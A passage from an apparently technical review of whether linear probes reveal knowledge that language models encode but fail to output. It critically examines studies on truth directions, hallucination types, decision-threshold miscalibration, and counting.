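| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

On ParaRel, the question text alone gives an AUROC of 0.83, which accounts for most of what the probe achieves above chance. On new topics both scores fall, with the question-only score dropping to 0.58, but the probe's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That assumes the contributions of the question text and the model's self-awareness simply add. An AUROC also has less room to rise from 0.83 than from 0.58, so the larger lead may be partly a ceiling effect. On Explain, the lead shrinks on new topics.

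The last column is more relevant to the encoding-output gap. On new topics, one-word confidence scores higher than the probe on both short-answer datasets. Combining the two raises the ParaRel score to 0.761 and slightly lowers the Mintaka score. So most of the information the probe detected about Llama itself, rather than about the questions, was available from Llama's output.

Kazei found that the size of this effect depends on the model. He wrote 784 questions, including some about obscure facts from before the models' training cutoffs, so that a probe could not predict errors just from a recent year in the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best classifier based on the prompt. On PopQA, an existing set of factual questions, the probe's lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. For Llama 3.2 3B, which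 is smaller than Qwen3-4B, it was 24.9 points. Kazei suggests that training explains the difference, because Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. He did not test this by training a model with and without that training.

Kazei's probes beat the prompt-based classifiers at telling whether a model was about to refuse a question or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. He argues that this is to be expected, because refusing is the model's own decision, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on the world and the model need not represent it. The refusal signal is real, but it doesn't show a model failing to act on what it encodes. When Kazei applied Qwen's output head to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the first word of "As of my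 knowledge cutoff", so the probe had found what the model was about to write.

### Recalling a fact and getting it right

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that even when a probe finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones, the direction may track something that only correlates with truth, such as a statement's length or whether it contains a negation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* proposes another correlate, whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject.

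The paper distinguishes two kinds of error. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it probably has no information about her and is producing a plausible city. This is an unassociated hallucination. If it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, it is using a strong association from its training data that is wrong for this question. This is an associated hallucination. In the paper's example, the same association gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

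To sort errors into the two groups, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Of 12,293 questions, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral 7B had similar numbers.

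The researchers then trained separate classifiers to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

| AUROC for detecting | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
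| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A high overall AUROC can hide poor detection of associated errors, because they are only 16% of Llama's errors. A single detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would still reach 0.89 on all errors together (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69). Associated errors make up a larger share of errors on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. For the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

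The same overlap limited refusal training. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. It also refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Even when it was trained on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of them.

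The sorting method guarantees some of this overlap, since an error counts as associated when it depends on the subject's name as much as correct answers do. But the paper also has evidence from measures that were not used in the sorting. For example, the activations at the subject's name are about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and smaller for unassociated errors.

On Llama's associated errors, the probe scores 0.69, while the probability of the answer is useless at 0.49, so the activations seem to contain a weak signal that this measure of confidence misses. But the probe may have only learned which kinds of question Llama tends to get wrong, such as questions about birthplaces, and a classifier given only the question could learn that too. These scores also don't measure whether the right city could be decoded from the activations when Llama named the wrong one.

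### Looking for truth without labels

Labels tell a probe what its trainers believe, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind their early finding of truth-like directions without labels. It takes a question, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activations for both. After subtracting the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, it trains a linear probe that gives the first version a probability *p*⁺ and the second *p*⁻. The probe minimises

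loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give zero loss. For example, a probe could detect whether a question has an even number of words, giving *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if it does, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero and doesn't favour truth over word count. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe on real activations could compute such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues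 tested whether probes do this in practice.

One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two standard clustering methods recovered whether a review was positive. The researchers then ended a randomly chosen half of the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The clustering methods now sorted prompts by their final word, as did many CCS probes, some perfectly. Whether a CCS probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

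When the distraction was more realistic, a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the appended label. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the methods predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt stated it more insistently. When the prompt only implied her opinion, through examples in which she always gave wrong answers about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers on that topic, while the clustering methods mostly still predicted the right ones.

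These experiments show that the methods' success depends on truth being the most prominent feature in the dataset, which researchers can't check without labels. They don't show that every earlier result was an accident, because they add a prominent feature on purpose. But even a harmless instruction to interpret questions literally made the methods noticeably more accurate for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA.

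In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help alignment methods directly, and about 70% confident of the same for similar methods. They also reported that they had tried to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

Later work supports the criticism. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a newer label-free method and deliberately tested it on a hopeless task, picking the preferred poem when the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava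 et al., 2026) built three kinds of dataset, in which truth was not the most prominent feature, the two classes were unbalanced, or some questions had no definite answer. No technique tested was reliable on any of the three.

So when a label-free probe disagrees with a model's answer, the probe may be detecting Alice's view rather than the model's own knowledge. Training the probe with labels removes most of this ambiguity, but the probe then measures agreement with the people who wrote the labels.

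### "Probe right, model wrong"

Papers often count the cases in which the probe was right and the model wrong. The two accuracies nearly determine this count, so it is not the direct evidence of hidden knowledge that it appears to be. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time and the model 50% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the probe is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5% of cases. Even if their errors are related, the figure must lie between 45% and 50%. The count also doesn't depend on where the probe's accuracy comes from. A calculator that is always right would be right in every case where the model is wrong, without any access to the model.

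*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get past this problem. The researchers asked seven models how many items were in a bracketed list, a task many models do badly. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. OLMo 2 32B kept giving the same few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B undercounted.

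The researchers trained a linear regression probe to predict the true count from the last layer's activation at the answer position, and rounded its prediction to the nearest whole number. They tested it on 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. The fourth column of the table is the probe's accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate.

| Model | Model right | Probe right | Expected "probe right, model wrong" | Actual | Probe right when model is wrong |
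|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 92.7% | 39.4% | 37.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 97.9% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 96.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.5% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | 55.9% | 54.8% | 90.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | 67.1% | 66.5% | 95.3% |

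The actual counts match the products to within about two percentage points. OLMo has nearly seven times as many "probe right, model wrong" cases as Qwen 72B, mainly because it makes more mistakes. According to the paper, these counts are not evidence of anything special in the activations.

The last column is evidence because it covers only the lists the model miscounted. On these, the probe recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 11 to 26% for always guessing the most common true count among them. A probe trained to predict the number the model actually wrote was right in 40 to 76% of these cases, so the main probe was not just decoding the wrong answer and landing close to the true one. This last comparison is easy to over-interpret, however, because the model computes the number it writes from its own activations,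 so a failure to recover that number reflects the limits of the regression.

The probe may not be reading a count in the usual sense. When the researchers fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it was wrong every time, at all four layers they tried. Its average prediction stayed near 10 however long the list was. When they left out only one length, such as 12, and trained on the others, it was right on that length more than 70% of the time. A probe can therefore distinguish lengths within the training range, including one it wasn't trained on, but the activations have no single direction along which the count keeps increasing.

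The probe may also be relying on the length of the prompt. Common English words are usually one token each, so a list's length in tokens nearly determines the number of items, whether or not the model has counted them. A probe that relied on length would fail on lists of random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item.

When prompted to list the items before answering, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo gave the correct number 97 to 100% of the time. Correcting their direct answers by changing the models' internal computation was much harder. Reversing the output of a late layer's neural network at half strength corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models and 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, this corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

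### Controls that a claim of a gap needs

A convincing claim of an encoding-output gap needs most of the following:

- Labels that don't depend on how an answer is worded. Logic and arithmetic provide exact ones.
- A classifier that sees only the text, trained on the same examples as the probe and tested on new topics or structures. If part of the input is supposed to matter, removing it should hurt the probe. In the yes-or-no version of Villuri and colleagues' task, taking away the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.817, so the premises mattered, but less than the headline score suggests.
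- A score from the model's own output, with the same metric and as much fitting as the probe gets.
- The probe's accuracy on the model's errors alone, with baselines for those same cases.
- A task on which the method should find nothing. On navigation problems too long for Qwen3-0.6B to follow, Villuri and colleagues' probe reached only 0.58.

The findings that hold up best concern properties that the prompt determines but that simple features of its wording don't reveal. These include logical validity and the danger of putting a particular object in a particular place, although the signal for danger was only moderate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested a third, the kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified it 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings.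 The finding on the count in a list also belongs in this group if it survives a check for prompt length.

Claims about a general sense of truth or correctness have the weakest support. Much of the signal comes from the question, the form of the answer or the model's confidence. The rest varies widely between models and is weakest for errors that come from strong associations. The evidence for factual knowledge in *Inside-Out* is of intermediate strength. Recognising hard questions doesn't help a probe in that study, but the study includes neither a text-only classifier nor a fitted output score.

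## Is the answer lost at the decision threshold?

Qwen3-0.6B's 1,200 YES answers are useful to examine because a one-word answer depends only on the logit margin. If the margins are higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, a badly placed threshold is keeping that distinction out of the answers. Villuri and colleagues found that the misplaced threshold accounts for most of the gap.

### The task

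Their 30 argument patterns each take 8 to 16 steps of deduction and appear in 20 topics, giving 600 sets of premises. Each set comes with its true conclusion and a corrupted copy with one edit. In 527 copies, the edit reverses the conclusion's meaning. In 46, it replaces a name with another from the premises. In the other 27, it swaps two parts of the sentence, for example changing "the application builds and the module passes its tests" to "the module builds and the application passes its tests." The prompt lists the premises and one conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion follows with a single word, YES or NO.

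Besides these 1,200 items, the model answered YES to 503 false conclusions that a program had generated using fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt did not change the results.

The probe had an AUC of 0.964 and the margin had 0.887. Two scores that used only the text had lower AUCs: 0.759 for word overlap between the conclusion and premises, and 0.642 for a general text encoder.

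The probe still works moderately well without the premises, so some of its signal is the plausibility of the conclusion. Plausibility hardly helps with conclusions that keep the same words but swap who does what to whom, and on these the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This is the best evidence that the model had checked the logic, though it comes from only 46 conclusions. Villuri and colleagues ran these tests only on the probe, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 comes from plausibility.

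### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would fall below zero, on the NO side.

The researchers then fitted a single new threshold, τ. They chose the τ that worked best on 29 patterns, applied it to the remaining pattern, and repeated this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with τ close to 2.93 each time. With this threshold, the rule accepts a conclusion only if YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO.

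If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of at most about 80%, so the new threshold is about as accurate as any threshold on the model's ranking could be. The probe was right on 89.8% of the same items. Changing the threshold closes 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, without using any activations.

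The other 9 points seem to come from the readout direction. Along that direction, valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. In Qwen3-4B, both figures are 3.74.

The repair works without labels, since placing the threshold at the median margin gave the same 81.0%. But this requires a batch of questions and the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. The designer of a test has both, but the user of a model usually doesn't.

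### Four worked examples

Putting four solved problems in the prompt had almost the same effect. Villuri and colleagues took these four problems from two patterns and tested the model on 1,120 items from the other 28 patterns.

| Qwen3-0.6B | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
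| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples lowered the margins until some fell on each side of zero, but the margins still ranked the items about as accurately as before. The examples therefore seem to have taught the model little logic. They reordered the items somewhat (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79), so they did not shift every margin by exactly the same amount. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so reasoning must have improved the verdict itself.

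In other tasks, worked examples can do more than recentre the margins. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two labelled examples hardly helped, but 16 reliably improved the ranking in 8 of 11 tests. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the reported scores correspond to a rise in AUC from about 0.44 to 0.63.

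### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of the margin with the AUC of a probe to distinguish three cases.

| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
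| Absence | Low | About the same as the margin | Nothing |

The toy model with readout direction (1, 1) is miscalibrated, and the one with (1, 0) is misaligned. Real models can fall between these categories. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, but the probe beats the margin by 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), which suggests slight misalignment. "Absence" means only that a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the logits show.

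### Ninety prompts and three sizes

If the offset hides the verdict, a prompt that changes the offset should change the accuracy even when the ranking stays the same. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models from three families, with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 of 120 combinations where the labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was no better than guessing.

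Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose margins are all on one side of the threshold has to score 50%. It is more informative that the ranking changed much less than the accuracy. The margin's AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 for Phi-3.5-mini, but ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The threshold also has to be refitted for each prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77 to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63 to 75% on phrasings whose offsets differed by two standard deviations.

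Larger models had little need of the repair.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

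The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when it could reply freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and were scored as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the rest. An evaluation based only on the replies would also have shown a gap here, but the cause was a failure to follow the format.

The probe is still more accurate than the model at these sizes, but not by enough to be of much practical use. Qwen3-4B got 82 of 1,200 items wrong, and the probe got 63.4% of those right, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also got about 30 items wrong that the model got right, so the net gain was about 22 items.

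### Mazes and arbitrary symbols

To remove plausibility altogether, Villuri and colleagues wrote a task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path, so a classifier given only the position scores exactly 0.500.

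Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe was barely better, so there was no verdict to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin therefore had about 43% of the probe's advantage over chance, compared with over 80% in the logic task, and the best threshold would bring accuracy to only about 56%. The researchers' own scheme would place this case closer to misalignment, although they call it a miniature version of the logic result. The larger Qwen3-1.7B fits the threshold account better, with a margin AUC of 0.799 on mazes and an accuracy that rose from 52.5% to 70.9% after correction.

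Another failure appeared on the 30 prompts with arbitrary labels, where the models had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's margin was 0.03, so in nearly every pair of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the model favoured "B" more for the invalid one. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy with a fitted threshold stayed at about 50%. Swapping the two answers would fix it without access to activations, but only if someone already knew that the ranking was reversed. None of the three regimes covers this case, because the margin is informative but ordered the wrong way.

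Laubrock makes the same objection to the threshold account, using an example with ordinary words. He asked base models whether negated statements were true, such as a statement that a certain city is not in China. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in every model, but OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time. Part of this looks like another offset, but the two models also ranked the statements poorly. His figures imply a margin AUC of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus, meaning that Apertus tended to favour "True" more for false statements than for true ones. Both models need a new threshold, but that alone would not bring them close to the probes' performance.

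### An older problem in prompted classification

Researchers knew about shifted thresholds before the current work on hidden knowledge. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) examined how GPT-3 classifies texts after a few labelled examples. The smallest version tested favoured labels that appeared often among the examples or near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Changing only the order of four examples could raise accuracy from 54% to 93%.

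These biases mostly shifted the whole output distribution. For one prompt, counting a review as positive only when the probability of "Positive" exceeded 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. To find a correction without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618, so they rescaled the probabilities to make the two labels equally likely for that input. This is the same as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.618. Across tasks, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

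Estimating the offset from meaningless input did not work for the logic task. Accuracy reached only 55.9%, and the estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on which meaningless input was used. The offset for this task seems to depend on real content, so measuring it requires real questions. The earlier work also suggests that the order of examples can move the threshold, so the four worked examples might not have centred the margins so exactly in a different order.

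Examples can also cause errors that no threshold corrects. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), misleading sets of examples reduced the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to 0%. Calibration like Zhao and colleagues' restored accuracy in arithmetic but left it 40 percentage points short on a task about categories.

Newer models still show label bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models, including reasoning models, strongly favour "yes" and others "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found biases toward particular forms of answer across ten frontier models, but with different causes. A model may prefer the word "yes", the option printed first, or agreement itself. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes-or-no question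 raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31 to 203% in English. Researchers who score yes-or-no answers in a probe study without measuring the margin can easily mistake such a bias for concealed knowledge.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap that may or may not be of this kind. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, in which the prompt describes a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes trained on ordinary causal questions recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 97% of the time. The models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, gave the right yes-or-no answer 35 to 53% of the time.

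Ding and Zhang recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each question, but they don't report how well the margin between them ranks the questions, so their results can't directly separate miscalibration from misalignment. How often each model answered "Yes" gives a partial test. The table shows seven of their models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no.

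| Model | Answered "Yes" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.8% | 47.2% |

A bad threshold could explain the first four models, which said "Yes" to nearly everything, but it can't fully explain the other three. If the margins of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.9, a threshold that produced 70% "Yes" answers would still give a balanced accuracy of about 75%. The model scored 51%, so its margins must rank these questions badly. This would be expected if common sense is interfering, because it raises the margin on some questions and lowers it on others, which no single threshold can correct.

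Ding and Zhang report one result that suggests the opposite. They applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a slope and a threshold to a score, to the answers of Qwen2.5 7B. They dismiss the outcome as an artefact because a single threshold at about −6.15 separated the calibration questions perfectly. But a miscalibrated model would produce just this pattern, with scores that rank the questions correctly around a threshold far from zero. They don't describe the calibration questions in detail. The correct answer in this part of the study also appears to have been "Yes" throughout, so a rise in "Yes" answers can't show whether the new threshold distinguished between questions.

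In a different format, where the options were the two possible causal directions, labelled A and B, the same model chose correctly every time. The correct direction was always option A in the reported analysis, so a preference for A would have helped. That preference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the model chose A only about 38% of the time when A stood for "Yes, it causes it" and B for "No". The format can apparently affect whether the information reaches the output.

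Two interventions by Ding and Zhang are weaker evidence than they seem. They computed a direction from pairs of questions in which one reverses the other's cause and effect, then removed it at layer 27. For 30 pairs that fit common sense, this eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for a question and its reversal, so the signal reaches the output on those questions. They also took 42 questions that the model got wrong and replaced the last token's activation with one from a commonsense question that it got right. This corrected 24 of them, compared with 13 for a random replacement. But they describe layer 27 as the last layer, so only the output head runs after the replacement, and the model just gives the other question's answer.

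The probe's 97% is also open to doubt. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% on the others. Because they released the probabilities for each question, anyone could calculate the missing AUC without running the models again.

### Moving the threshold inside a model

Villuri and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. Their method works only for one-word answers, because a model that names a record label or writes triage advice has no single margin to inspect. They also never changed an activation, so they can't say what inside the model sets the offset.

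In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did intervene, but on a different task. Their questions describe an object's state and ask whether using a certain tool on it is wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to 3 by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the object, and the right answer is "Yes" when the score is above zero. A model's sensitivity is how steeply its "Yes" answers increase with the score. Its criterion is the score at which it says "Yes" half the time. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 needed too high a score before saying "Yes", the opposite of Qwen3-0.6B's error.

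Dong and colleagues steered four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters towards "Yes", then trained an unsteered copy of each to reproduce the steered answers. In Qwen3-8B, the criterion (the decision threshold) moved from 2.33 to −2.11. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models, and AUC on five other benchmarks changed by at most 0.02. Training on answers produced by steering with a random vector moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. A model's threshold can therefore move with little change in its ranking. In a related test, adding a constant to the logit of one answer word worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons, as expected if steering only moved the threshold.

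The new criterion raised accuracy by only one to five percentage points, whereas training the same models on correct answers raised it by 17 to 24. This comparison slightly understates the threshold's role, because the shift overshot in Qwen3-8B and training can add new abilities. Still, a badly placed threshold probably caused only a small part of these models' errors, although it accounted for most of the gap in Qwen3-0.6B.

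## Is the answer stored in a form the output layer does not read?

A better threshold helps only if the logits rank the answers well. When they don't, a probe can still succeed if the answer is somewhere in the model where the output head can't use it. This can happen in three ways:

- The final hidden state contains the answer along a direction that the output head ignores, like the readout direction (1, 0) in the two-number model. Retraining the output head alone should then recover it.
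- A late layer writes over an answer that earlier layers had ready. Removing that layer's contribution should bring the answer back.
- The answer stays at the token positions where the model worked it out and never reaches the last position, which the output head reads. A probe at the last position should then fail, and restating the information close to the question should help.

Most of the evidence comes from counting, where every prompt has an exact answer and small models often get it wrong.

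### Counting cats

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that when a language model counts items in a text, its output head does not use the count. Garcia's main model, Qwen3-8B, read short passages and answered questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The passages also mentioned similar animals and varied in length, so length did not indicate the answer. When Garcia restricted the model to the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing.

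Linear probes did far better. Their R², the share of the variation in the true count that their predictions explain, reached 0.997. Garcia then compared the probes' directions with the output head's rows for number tokens. The absolute cosine between them averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032, so they were almost perpendicular. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count in a direction that the digit logits don't read. He found the same pattern in Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

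He thinks training does little to align the two. It pushes the row for "3" towards the hidden states that come before a "3" in the training text, and most of those occur in dates, numbered lists and other places where nothing has been counted. Training the digit rows on sums left the cosine at about 0.01 and did not improve counting. Training them on counting raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%.

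### What a cosine near zero means

Almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and the average absolute cosine between two random directions in that space is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 0.012. Garcia's 0.016 is therefore close to what two unrelated directions would give. He reports this baseline and also shows that features the model is about to express align more closely with the output head. A probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115 with the output head.

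But the output head can still read a direction when the cosine is small. When the hidden state moves, a token's logit changes by the length of the token's row times the distance moved times the cosine. The digit rows have an average length of 1.46, so if one more cat moved the hidden state by 20 units, a cosine of 0.03 would change a digit's logit by about 0.9. That more than doubles the digit's odds against a token whose logit stays the same. In Garcia's training experiment, accuracy doubled while the cosine stayed within the range he calls orthogonal.

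The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to compare, because the direction that best predicts the count can differ from the direction in which hidden states move as the count rises. Garcia estimated this second direction from differences between average activations in the last few layers. Its cosine was 0.038, three times the random level.

A bigger problem for his explanation is that Qwen3-8B counted the items correctly 88.7% of the time when they appeared in ordinary sentences such as "In the park, I saw ...", even though the cosine was still only 0.015. If the cosine is near zero whether the model succeeds or fails, it can't by itself explain the failure.

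### How precise is the count?

The probes that scored 0.997 read the average activation over the counted words, while the output head reads only the last token's activation. Garcia also probed the last token and found an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. But the 33 layers after layer 2 can convert the count into another form, so there is no reason to expect the count's direction at layer 2 to match one that the output head reads.

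R² also makes rough and precise probes look alike. It is already 0.977 at layer 0, before the model has done much computation. For the counts in that test, this corresponds to a typical error of 0.58 items. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the prediction would give the wrong count about 39% of the time. After the first few layers, R² rises to 0.997, the typical error falls to 0.21, and rounding would fail about 2% of the time. At the last layer, R² was 0.974 in a test with counts from 1 to 9, and rounding would fail about 23% of the time. The count therefore seems to be less precise where the output head reads it than after the first few layers.

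### Retraining nine rows

If the output head does not read the count, retraining its digit rows should be enough to recover the count. Garcia retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9. In a separate experiment, he left the output head unchanged and used LoRA, a standard method, to train a small correction to the attention weights. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it could choose only digits, when it could choose any token, and when it wrote freely.

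| Change to the model | Digits only | Any token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention update | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

(The 60.3% comes from rows trained specifically to beat the other tokens.)

The rise from 13.7% to 60.7% is better evidence than the cosines. Nothing before the output head changed, so the final hidden state must have contained information about the count that the original rows did not extract. However, with only nine digits, the retrained rows are just a linear probe trained on labelled examples, which shows that the count can be decoded from the final state.

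Garcia attributes the limit of about 60% partly to competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens. That can't explain the first column, where no other token competes. A different training method raised it only to 67.5%. A more likely reason is that the count is less precise in the last layer. Retrained rows reached 93.8% on an earlier set of prompts, so the limit also depends on the prompts.

The 0% in free generation comes from the output format. In a separate test, the model with retrained rows never wrote a digit within its first eight tokens. The original model nearly always did, and it was right 25.5% of the time. When Garcia blocked all tokens except digits during generation, the model with retrained rows gave the right count 59.2% of the time.

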